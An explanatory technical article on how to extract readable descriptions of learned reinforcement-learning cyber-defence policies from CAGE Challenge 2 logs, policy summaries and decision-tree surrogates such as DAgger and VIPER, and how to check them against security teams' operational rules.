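# Extracting a learned reinforcement-learning policy and checking it against the operational rules of security teams

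## What a learned policy is and what it means to extract one

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many thousands of attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. It ends up with a policy, a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. In most current work the policy is a neural network, so the rule exists only as numerical weights, which nobody can read like a written procedure. Policy extraction is the attempt to describe the policy's behaviour in a form that a person, or a program that checks rules, can use.

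This matters in the defence of computer networks, where researchers have trained agents to watch for signs of an intruder and decide whether to wipe a machine, disconnect it or leave it alone. Security teams already have written instructions for these situations, and a team considering a learned defender would want to know whether it follows them.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set it out for network defence after a workshop with 25 specialists. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward r. The model assumes that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led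 there. A run of steps from a starting state to some end point is an episode. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability of action a given state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, all rewards count equally. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about a third as much.

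A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives probabilities, such as 0.7 for one action and 0.3 for another, and whoever runs it must decide how to choose an action from them. If the operator draws at random according to the probabilities, the second action comes up about three times in ten, but if the operator always takes the most likely action, it never does. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained a stochastic defender and always executed its most likely action. KEEP, a defender built for a later and larger benchmark, is usually run with random draws. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, traced 88.9% of the episode-to-episode variation in KEEP's results to those draws. A description of a policy therefore has to state how the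 policy is run.

In network defence, the defender never has the true state. The disk of a single workstation may hold a terabyte of it, as Hicks and colleagues point out, and an intruder hides the part that matters most. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, gives stolen passwords as an example. The agent instead receives an observation o, made up of alerts and other evidence, some of it wrong. This is called partial observability. The policy becomes π(a | o), or a function of the whole series of past observations if the agent has a memory. An action can then be judged against the true state or against what the agent observed. Wiping a healthy machine after a false alarm is a mistake given the true state but may be sensible given the alert.

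### The running case: CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2 was a public competition to build a defender for a small simulated company network. A "gym" is a simulator in which agents train. The CAGE working group of TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, ran the competition, and its *Call for Submissions* set the entry period as 1 April to 11 July 2022. Researchers still use the task. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a network of 13 machines behind firewalls: five user machines, three company servers alongside the defender's own machine, and an operational group of four, including the server the attacker is trying to reach.

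The attacker follows a script, and *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' own account, describes three versions. "B-line" has the network layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. "Meander" has to explore, and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The third does nothing, to test whether the defender can recognise that there is no threat. Each episode begins with the attacker holding root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, from which the defender cannot dislodge it. To spread, it must find other machines, identify the services they run, exploit a flaw in one of those services and then escalate to root. On the operational server, it can then use an action called Impact to disrupt the company's work.

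The defender takes one action per step.

| Action | Effect | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Does nothing | none |
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for signs of attack | none |
| Analyse | Examines one machine in depth | none |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service on one machine, on which the attacker wastes steps | none |
| Remove | Clears the attacker off one machine, but fails if the attacker has root | none |
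| Restore | Returns one machine to a known good state, even if the attacker has root | 1 point |

The eight kinds of decoy bring the number of action types that need a target to eleven. Applying each type to 13 machines and adding Sleep and Monitor gives 145 possible actions. The observation is a string of 52 bits, four for each machine. It also contains false alarms, which *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) attributes to the simulator's ordinary users, whose activity can look like an attack.

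A successful exploit usually gives the attacker limited access, and the escalation that follows always succeeds unless the defender clears the machine first. Remove works without a penalty in the short interval before escalation, but only Restore works afterwards. A defender that cannot tell from its observation whether escalation has happened has to guess, spend a step on Analyse, or use Restore to be safe and accept the penalty.

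Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as a sum of penalties:

reward = −0.1 × (ordinary machines under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender used Restore) − 10 × (1 if Impact succeeded)

The "− 1" in the first bracket excludes the machine that the attacker holds from the start. The organisers added up the rewards over episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, without discounting, and the best possible return is 0. In the organisers' baseline scores against B-line over 100 steps, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, a defender that always sleeps averages −1,134, a simple rule that uses only Restore averages −184, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm averages −30. The best competition entry against that attacker averaged about −11.5.

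### What the return leaves out

Two defenders in this game can have the same average return even if one wipes a machine at the first sign of trouble and the other leaves an intruder in full control of it to the end. In an invented example, the attacker gains root on one more user machine with eleven steps left in every episode, and then does nothing else. The first defender loses 0.1 on the step of the break-in and 1 point for restoring the machine on the next step, for a total of −1.1. The second does nothing and loses 0.1 on each of the eleven steps, which is also −1.1. The formula gives one Restore the same penalty as ten steps of root access on a user machine. That rate was a choice, and the head of a security team might choose a very different one.

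Defenders that behave very differently can earn similar returns. Nyberg and colleagues tested defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines under automated attack. For comparison, they included a defender that did nothing and a hand-written rule that responded to every alert by shutting down or isolating machines. Against the more wide-ranging of two attackers, with no simulated users present, the mean return was −11,020 for doing nothing and −11,586 for the rule, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either. Break-ins caused all of the loss when the defender did nothing. Under the rule, they caused 1,344 points of the loss, and disruption by the defender itself caused the other 10,242. Neither defender was learned, but researchers add up a learned policy's return in the same way. Kiely and colleagues also found very different strategies with similar rewards among the learned entries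 to CAGE Challenge 2.

### Three questions in one

People who ask what the policy does usually want to know at least one of three things, and evidence that answers one may not help with the others.

Recorded episodes can show, within limits, how the policy behaves in the situations it meets. The policy gives an action for each of the about 4.5 quadrillion possible values of a 52-bit string, but the great majority will never occur in any episode. Which values occur depends on the attacker's script, the simulated users and the defender's own earlier actions. A statement such as "it restores a server about twice per episode" therefore describes the policy together with a particular attacker and network, and it may stop being true when either changes.

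Or they may want to know why the policy chose an action, including which parts of the observation it depended on and what the network computed from them. Nyberg and colleagues write that they could analyse what their agents did but could not directly interpret the behaviours that the policies had encoded. One of their learned defenders acted much like the hand-written rule, only more aggressively. They suspect the reason is that the rule reacted only to alerts on the affected machine, while the learned defender could also react to alerts on connected machines. The two would look similar in a log of shutdowns, but they could behave quite differently if the connections between machines changed.

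The remaining question is whether the people responsible for the network would accept the policy's conduct. Complete answers to the other two questions would not settle this one, because the standard comes from outside the policy. McFadden and colleagues mention a defence policy that locks every account, which can score highly under badly chosen rewards but is useless. In less extreme cases, the answer depends on who has to approve a step or what a team must save before taking it. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open research problem the question of which automated actions the policy documents of security operations centres would permit. For *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues interviewed government and outside experts. The requirements they collected included logs of an agent's decisions and its rationale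 for them, and a way for human operators to redirect or stop it. CAGE Challenge 2 has no action for asking permission or for copying a disk before a Restore, so a perfect return in that game is no evidence of whether a policy would do either.

Extraction means producing a usable description of a policy's behaviour, which can be anything from a count of actions in recorded episodes to a decision tree that copies the network's choices. Validation means testing whether that description is true of the policy, and whether the behaviour it describes meets a standard other than the reward used to train the policy. One possible source of such a standard is a playbook, a written procedure listing the steps a security team should take for a type of incident, their order and who must approve them.

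### How far learned defenders are from use

Rice and colleagues, writing in late 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023, and Oesch and colleagues reported much the same in 2024. Production networks do use automated playbooks, software that isolates or reinstalls a machine without human involvement when an alert matches a known pattern. Wolk and colleagues describe these playbooks as human-crafted decision logic and as brittle. People can at least read a playbook's rules, because someone wrote them down.

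Part of the obstacle is that an agent learns by making mistakes, which it cannot do on a network that people are using. It trains in a simulator instead, and Hicks and colleagues warn that it may learn the simulator's quirks, score very well there and act unpredictably elsewhere. But they also report that a British defence programme tried to move an agent from a simulator to a real system and had some success, though this took a great deal of engineering.

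The trial by Nyberg and colleagues is probably the best recent measure of the distance. Its network was larger than those in the earlier realistic tests they found, which all had fewer than ten machines. With simulated users present, their best learned defender averaged −8,597 against the wide-ranging attacker and −5,812 against a more targeted one. Five people with experience of log analysis did the same job and averaged −2,875 and −2,956, respectively. The sample is small, but the gap is large and came mostly from false alarms, which the people handled far better. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "still far from being practical to a real organization" and add that a single cost figure may not capture what users and operators need.

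SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) describes a pilot in which the United States Army is seeking agents that can change firewall settings and patch vulnerabilities on their own. The Army wants low token costs, which suggests that it has language-model agents in mind rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning, because providers bill language-model use by the token. Its other requirements include an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function.

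## Reading behaviour from recorded episodes

The audit trail that the Army asks for is also the simplest source for extracting a policy. An analyst runs the policy many times in a simulator, records what each side does and what happens to each machine, and counts how often each occurs. This method does not require access to the neural network's weights, and it works equally well on a hand-written defender.

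### From a log to tables

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, applied this method to two defenders from CAGE Challenge 2. The competition's evaluation script records both sides' actions at every step and the episode's total reward. An analyst can count actions from that output but cannot tell whether they achieved anything, because restoring a healthy server and restoring an infected one produce the same line. The researchers changed the script to also save the simulator's "true table", which lists the actual state of the 12 exposed machines, before every move by the defender. Because the network's state is the combination of its machines' states, they could follow each machine separately and match each action with its target's state before and after the step.

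Here is an invented excerpt from such a log, for one server:

| Step | Defender's action | Attacker's action | Server 1 before | Server 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Decoy on server 2 | Exploit on server 1 | no access | limited access |
| 21 | Restore on server 1 | Scan of server 2 | limited access | no access |
| 22 | Decoy on server 2 | Exploit on server 1 | no access | limited access |
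| 23 | Remove on server 1 | Exploit on server 1 | limited access | limited access |

Counting the actions in the second column gives two Decoys, one Restore and one Remove. A state-transition table counts, for each type of action, how often its target went from one state to another. Here Restore has a single entry, from limited access to no access. The duration of an intrusion is the number of steps from break-in to clearance. The intrusion that began at step 20 lasted one step. An episode timeline shows both sides' moves in order, coloured by type, which makes a repeated exchange of exploit and Restore easy to see.

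Step 23 is ambiguous because the defender moves first and the attacker second, but the log contains only the states at the start and end of the step. The Remove may have failed, making the new exploit redundant, or it may have worked and the exploit then let the attacker back in. The log would be identical in both cases. When the two sides act on different machines, their effects are independent and the analyst can assign each change to one of them. When they act on the same machine, the analyst would need another snapshot between the two moves to tell what each one did.

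This problem affects the "after" column more than the "before" column. The defender moves before the attacker, so the "before" column shows the exact state in which the defender acted. The study's most striking figures about the defenders depend only on the "before" column.

### Two strategies behind similar scores

The two defenders were Cardiffuni, which won the competition, and Mindrake, which came third. Claypoole and colleagues tested each defender against the three attackers at the three episode lengths. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of these nine configurations, or 9,000 per defender. The results followed the same general pattern as the official ones, although the researchers could not reproduce the exact figures.

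Cardiffuni scored slightly better than Mindrake in all six configurations with an active attacker. Against the inactive attacker, both defenders scored zero, the best possible score, and chose Sleep at nearly every step. Their strategies differed much more than their scores. Mindrake relied on decoys, while Cardiffuni relied on analysing machines and trying to remove the attacker from them. Remove alone made up about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions.

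The transition tables give the state in which each action found its target. These figures leave out the episodes with the inactive attacker.

| Action | State of the target beforehand | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Remove (defender) | Attacker has limited access | 0.12% of Mindrake's actions, 0.26% of Cardiffuni's |
| Restore (defender) | Attacker has limited access | 65–70% of Restores |
| Exploit (attacker) | Attacker already has root | 10–15% of exploits |
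| Escalate (attacker) | Attacker already has root | 40–45% of escalations |
| Discover services (attacker) | Attacker has already scanned it | about 40% of these scans |

Remove can only help when the attacker has limited access, and on these figures fewer than one in 200 of Cardiffuni's Removes met that condition. Claypoole and colleagues' description of this as "especially devastating" for Cardiffuni seems too strong, since Cardiffuni beat Mindrake in every configuration that had an active attacker. Remove carries no penalty in this game, and the defender has to choose an action at every step. The researchers also found that each defender fell back on its usual action when it had no successful exploit to respond to. For Cardiffuni that action was Remove, which does about as much as Sleep on a clean machine. The habit may still have weakened its defence, because it could have used those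 steps to place decoys.

Cardiffuni very probably defends the network mainly by using Restore, although a manager who saw only the action counts would conclude that it does so by removing intruders. The transition table shows that both defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Remove was hardly ever used on an intruder it could clear, so Restore must have cleared most of them. The timelines support this. When the attacker broke into a company server, the defender restored it immediately, and in the second half of many episodes the attacker's exploits alternated with the defender's Restore actions.

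For about two-thirds of those Restores, a Remove would have been enough because the attacker had only limited access, although the defender could not see that.

The figures for decoys are more favourable to the defenders. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that give the attacker root access immediately. Often more exploits then gained only limited access, which at least leaves the defender a chance to act before the attacker escalates.

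But the number of successful exploits did not fall steadily as the target's decoys increased. For Mindrake, almost all of the irregularity came from combining data from two parts of the network. Most exploits on user machines met no decoys, while those on company servers always met at least one. By the time the Meander attacker reached the servers, it usually faced two or more. The plots count successes without dividing by attempts, so a peak at three decoys may only mean that the attacker met three decoys more often than any other number. For Cardiffuni, splitting the data by part of the network did not explain the irregularity, but the peaks roughly matched how many machines had each number of decoys at the end of the episode. Counts can therefore misrepresent a policy when they combine different parts of the network.

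Some of the behaviour also reflects the design of the game. CAGE Challenge 2 runs decoys on working machines and gives no penalty for using them, whereas organisations commonly put decoys on dedicated machines and pay to run them. A defender trained with a realistic penalty might use fewer decoys. The attackers were also weak. Besides making the redundant moves in the table, they tended to repeat an exploit against the same service after it had failed.

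### Inspecting single steps

Totals over thousands of episodes can hide a rare but serious mistake. *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) describes a tool that lets users step through an episode in a web browser and stop at any point, as developers do with code in a debugger. One side of the screen shows the defender's estimate of whether an attack is under way, the measurements it receives and the probability that it will act. The other side shows the attacker's progress through the network. A log of executed actions omits those probabilities, so a defender that was 49% likely to act can leave the same record of inaction as one that was 1% likely to act.

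In the demonstration, a defender had to keep a service running for clients while blocking an intruder. When the attacker ran a port scan, which tries many connection points on a machine, the measurements jumped and the defender became very likely to act. When the attacker ran a ping scan, which only checks whether machines are there, the measurements did not change and the defender missed it. The demonstration also showed that if the attacker stayed passive for a long time, the defender could mistake ordinary client traffic for an attack. This finding is useful, but making it depends on someone thinking to look at a passive attacker.

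*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) offers a similar tool for CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions. It records both sides' actions, the network state as the defender perceived it and the true state. One chart plots the defender's actions in sequence and can reveal repetitive behaviour. A pie chart of action frequencies can expose a policy that has collapsed into using one or two actions. The user can also compare the perceived and true states at any step, so an analyst could check which Restores in the SRI study responded to misleading evidence. The tool works only after training has finished, supports two training algorithms and does not show the policy's internal workings. The paper demonstrates the interface but does not test whether it helps people understand a policy better.

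Action counts can also be split by time, as Dudman and Bull (2025) did in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* for CAGE Challenge 4, in which five defenders each guard their own part of a larger network. Each episode has three mission phases of equal length, and different parts of the network become critical as the mission proceeds. In their method, TERLA, a defender chooses among five plainly described actions, such as re-imaging the most compromised machine, and a fixed rule then finds the machine that fits. The log is easier to read because each entry gives the kind of target as well as the action.

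Over 100 episodes of 500 steps, the TERLA defenders acted 6–7% of the time, while defenders trained with standard proximal policy optimisation (PPO) acted about a third of the time. Their average returns were nearly the same, at −2,773 for TERLA and −2,825 for PPO. The TERLA defenders also changed their behaviour more from phase to phase, and took fewer Analyse and Remove actions late in the episode. A version that used one policy in all five positions restored machines more often from the second phase onwards.

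The policy may be adapting to the mission, but the attacker had also had more time to spread by then, which alone could change what the defender does. The policy received the phase as an input, although the rewards used in training did not depend on it. Averages over time cannot separate the two explanations.

Action counts can also be wrong in CAGE Challenge 4 because some actions take several steps. Restore, for example, takes five. If a defender requests another action before the current one finishes, the simulator silently changes the request to Sleep. The log therefore has to record the actions the simulator executed, because a count of requests would include actions that never happened.

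### Choosing which moments to show

9,000 episodes are too many to watch, and most steps in them are uninteresting. A policy summary is a small selection of moments meant to give a viewer a fair idea of how the policy behaves overall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 29 works on such summaries, 13 of which select short sequences of states and actions.

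The best-known selection method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It uses the action value Q(s, a), the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over all available actions. Suppose that in a quiet moment of the CAGE 2 game every action has a value between −12 and −13, because the worst choice is a needless Restore. The gap is 1, and a viewer would learn little from the choice. Later the attacker is one move from the operational server. The best action now has a value of −15 and the worst −60, so the gap is 45 and the moment belongs in the summary.

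The algorithm runs the agent and computes this gap at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the original experiments. When a new state has a larger gap than the least important clip, the algorithm replaces that clip with one around the new state. In the experiments, each clip covered 40 steps, including ten after the important state, so that viewers could see the context. After choosing a state, the algorithm skipped the next 50 states so that clips wouldn't overlap.

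Five clips chosen this way may all show the same kind of crisis. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important, so less dramatic moments can remain.

Amir and Amir point out that the gap between the best and worst actions may make little sense when an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. This matters in network defence, where an agent in CAGE Challenge 2 has 145 actions. One remedy is to measure the gap between the best and second-best actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) did this for Pacman, where several joystick directions are redundant. In the CAGE game, however, if two different decoys would both stop an attack,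 the best and second-best actions would have nearly equal values, and the algorithm could rate a critical moment as trivial.

The values also come from the agent itself. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, it will assign similar values to all its actions there, so the summary will leave out the moment a reviewer most needs to see.

Many network defenders, including Dudman and Bull's, have no action values because PPO learns a single value V(s) for each state. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculated action values for a small Pacman game with the formula Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. To use the formula on a network defender, an analyst would have to return the simulator to the same state and try each action, probably several times because the outcome is partly random. The paper also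 warns that high-gap states are not necessarily typical of the states a policy is trying to reach.

### What viewers learn from summaries

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pacman agents of different strength. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In one comparison, the opening clips misled people, probably because the strongest agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two most similar agents were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with basic HIGHLIGHTS.

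For one pair of agents, people chose much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident in their choice. Amir and Amir suspect this is because viewers of a short summary do not know what it left out.

Later results are mixed. Septon and colleagues asked people to identify what different agents prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped more than randomly chosen states in Pacman (159 participants), but made no significant difference in a motorway driving game (127 participants). Bar charts that split an action's value into separate rewards helped in both games. Septon and colleagues think the HIGHLIGHTS results may have differed because the driving game allowed only a narrow range of behaviour.

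The value gap can also select states that are useless for a particular purpose. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In high-gap states, the agent returned to its original path immediately after the one changed action, so the clips with and without the change looked almost identical.

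*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. A program turns 50 recorded episodes into written descriptions, and a language model summarises the patterns in them. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, the two formats did not differ significantly on any of three questions. Experts judged most of the statements correct, but no expert confirmed the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls. An analyst should test a claim like that against the log before relying on it.

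Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked 280 people to correct an agent in a simple grid game and then decide whether to accept the updated policy. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions in the situation they had just corrected judged correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the situation in which the two versions' scores differed most. This may be the most useful result for a security team that retrains its defender. Retraining can fix the incident that prompted it but make the defender worse elsewhere, and replaying that incident is a poor way to find out.

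Summarizing several defenders separately can also misrepresent how they behave as a team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people answered questions about teams of agents better with a summary of the team's coordination than with separate charts placed side by side. Each chart highlighted one agent's most likely sequence of tasks, but those sequences combined may not be the team's most likely behaviour. The same could happen with the five defenders of CAGE Challenge 4.

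All of these experiments used games or other simple tasks, and those that describe recruitment mostly relied on online platforms. Their measurements were also limited. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier user studies had focused on how capable an agent seemed and whether people should trust it. A viewer who can pick the higher-scoring agent has learned something the average return would have shown anyway. A security team has other questions, and it might do better to select clips by event, such as every Restore of a company server, than by value gap.

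### Situations that never occurred

Recorded episodes support some conclusions about rare events. Suppose a defender never restores the operational server in 1,000 episodes against the B-line attacker. If the defender had a probability p of restoring the server in each episode, the probability of seeing no restores in 1,000 episodes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.3%. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the defender restores the server in fewer than about three episodes per 1,000, provided that the attacker, the network and the simulated users stay the same.

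More episodes of the same kind would lower that figure, but they would not show how the policy responds to an attacker who behaves differently. For instance, an intruder who switches to another service after a failed exploit could produce combinations of alerts that are not in the log. To find out, an analyst has to construct those observations and feed them to the policy, or build a readable model of the policy that covers them.

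## Copying the policy into decision trees, rules and state machines

A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst trains to copy a policy. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates of learned policies, and half of them use decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, and each branch ends at a leaf that holds one action. The first question in a tree for a CAGE 2 defender might be whether the operational server's four bits show a break-in. If they do, the branch ends at a leaf that holds Restore; otherwise, the next question is about another server.

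To get training data, an analyst runs the policy and records each observation with the action that followed. CART, a standard algorithm, builds the tree from the top down. It tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the observations by action, and repeats this within each resulting group. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group in which the policy took action k. It is 0 when the group contains a single action and 0.5 when the group is split evenly between two actions. CART stops splitting when the groups are pure enough or the tree reaches a size limit.

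The finished tree gives an action for every possible observation, including those that never occurred in a recorded episode. In regions without data, that action depends on where the algorithm happened to put its splits, and the policy may take a different one.

### Why plain imitation fails

A tree fitted to the policy's own episodes works badly when it replaces the policy. The two CAGE 2 defenders described earlier cleared most intrusions within one or two steps, so their logs contain few long intrusions. Suppose a tree copied from one of them misses one break-in. A few steps later, the attacker has root and is moving to other machines, a situation that rarely appears in the training data. The tree's next choices are little better than guesses, and each new error leads to situations even less like those in the log.

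Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the size of the problem. Let an episode last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the copy picks a wrong action in the situations that the original meets. The expected total cost J then satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

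The bound contains T² because the first error can happen at any of T steps, and every step after it may also go wrong. With 100 steps and an error rate ε of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If errors did not compound, the extra cost would be at most Tε, or 0.1. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so no better guarantee holds for plain imitation in general.

Compounding errors matter when an analyst runs the tree instead of the policy, or uses the tree to predict how whole episodes will end. They do no direct harm if people only read the tree, because the policy still chooses every action.

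### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data in the situations that the copy itself reaches. For a tree, it works like this:

1. Run the policy and record its action in each situation.
2. Fit a tree to these data.
3. Run the tree and record the situations it reaches.
4. Query the policy for its action in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
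5. Fit a new tree to all the data so far, and return to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the tree that does best in validation. In the early rounds, the policy can take some of the actions in step 3, because a poor tree may reach situations that a better one never would. The simplest version, in which the tree takes every action after the first round, often did best in practice.

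The guarantee is now J(tree) ≤ J(policy) + uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the trees' error rate in the situations they reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one error can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

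In the original DAgger experiments, a person supplied the right actions for a racing game, and a planning program did so for Super Mario Bros. A neural network can supply actions for an almost unlimited number of states with little computation, which makes DAgger well suited to extraction.

DAgger treats all errors alike. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives each situation a weight:

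w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

This is how much the return would fall if the tree took the worst action in situation s and the policy then took over. For a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, it equals the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. VIPER follows the DAgger steps, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data, choosing situations with probability proportional to their weight. CART then fits a tree to that sample.

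In an invented example, 100 situations each occur once. In 99 of them little is happening, and a wrong action carries a penalty of 0.1. In the other, the attacker is about to take over the operational server, and the penalty is 10. Weighting each situation by its penalty gives a total weight of 19.9, so the critical situation goes from 1% of the original data to about half of the weighted sample.

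| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in | the critical situation | ten quiet situations |
| Fidelity | 99% | 90% |
| Loss | 10 | 1 |
| Error rate in the weighted sample | about 50% | about 5% |

An algorithm that minimises errors would choose tree A from the original data and tree B from the weighted sample.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between a copy's agreement with the original policy and the reward it earns can be far wider. In their example corridor, the best prize is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The original policy walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

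The right-walking copy is almost useless as a description of the original policy, although it scores better on VIPER's measure and would be the better choice as a replacement. VIPER's weights also come from the reward, so they omit whatever the reward leaves out. If a defender usually analyses a server before restoring it, but the order makes almost no difference to the return, the weighted sample will contain few of those decisions and the tree may get the order wrong. A reviewer studying evidence collection would need different weights.

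For policies without action values, such as those trained with PPO, VIPER uses the log-probability of each action, Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). The weight on a state then depends on how improbable the policy makes its least likely action. This probably reflects the policy's confidence more than the damage an error would do, especially with 145 actions, most of which a trained defender will almost never choose.

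Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object to DAgger's extra data because some of the added situations might never occur when the policy is in control, yet they still shape the tree. Their method, Dpic, can work from the policy's own recorded episodes and gives every action a penalty based on its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). VIPER weights all errors in a given situation equally, whereas Dpic penalizes disastrous errors more than harmless ones. If an intruder has only limited access to a server, for example, choosing Remove instead of Restore may do no harm, while choosing Sleep may lose the server.

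Li and colleagues tested Dpic on standard control tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. Its trees kept more of the original policy's return than trees trained by plain imitation, and matched that policy's behavior more closely. Without an added penalty for disagreeing with the policy, Dpic worked only with large trees.

### What VIPER proved about its trees

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues were mainly interested in proving properties of a policy. A decision tree divides all possible observations into regions with simple boundaries, which makes it much easier to check by computer than a neural network.

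The researchers' largest comparison of VIPER with DAgger used Atari Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that matched the neural network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The researchers could not prove that the tree always wins because they did not have the game's equations of motion, so they computed how far the seven numbers could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five situations. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

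They could prove more about a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing, but a program that searches for violations of logical formulas found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers could fix this by adding a question at the top of the tree that selected a safer action in that region, or by lengthening the paddle slightly. After either repair, the program proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball's speed stays within set limits. Each check took about five seconds.

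The third task was cart-pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. A tree with one question and two leaves earned the maximum return of 200. The proof that it keeps the pole up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a small disturbance. The network and the tree copied from it both earned perfect returns, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall too far. The researchers had to train another tree from a classical controller designed for stability.

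These proofs hold only for the trees. The oscillating paddle was an error in the toy Pong tree that the original network did not share, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had errors of its own. The proofs therefore apply to a security team's defender only if the team runs the tree itself instead of the network it was copied from.

There is also no general guarantee that VIPER's tree will perform as well as the network. The theory behind the weighting requires a convex loss function, one with no false minima. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so VIPER is a heuristic, though it worked well in these tests.

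### Trees too large to read

A tree that a program can check quickly may still be far too large for a person to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copied a team of agents into one tree per agent, using 100,000 recorded decisions and 50 inputs. Each tree had about 1,800 questions when paths were limited to 15 questions, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. A reader can still follow a single decision, which involves at most 15 or 20 questions, but not the whole policy. Counting how often each input appears gives a rough overview. In those trees, 18% of the questions were about the distance to the nearest target.

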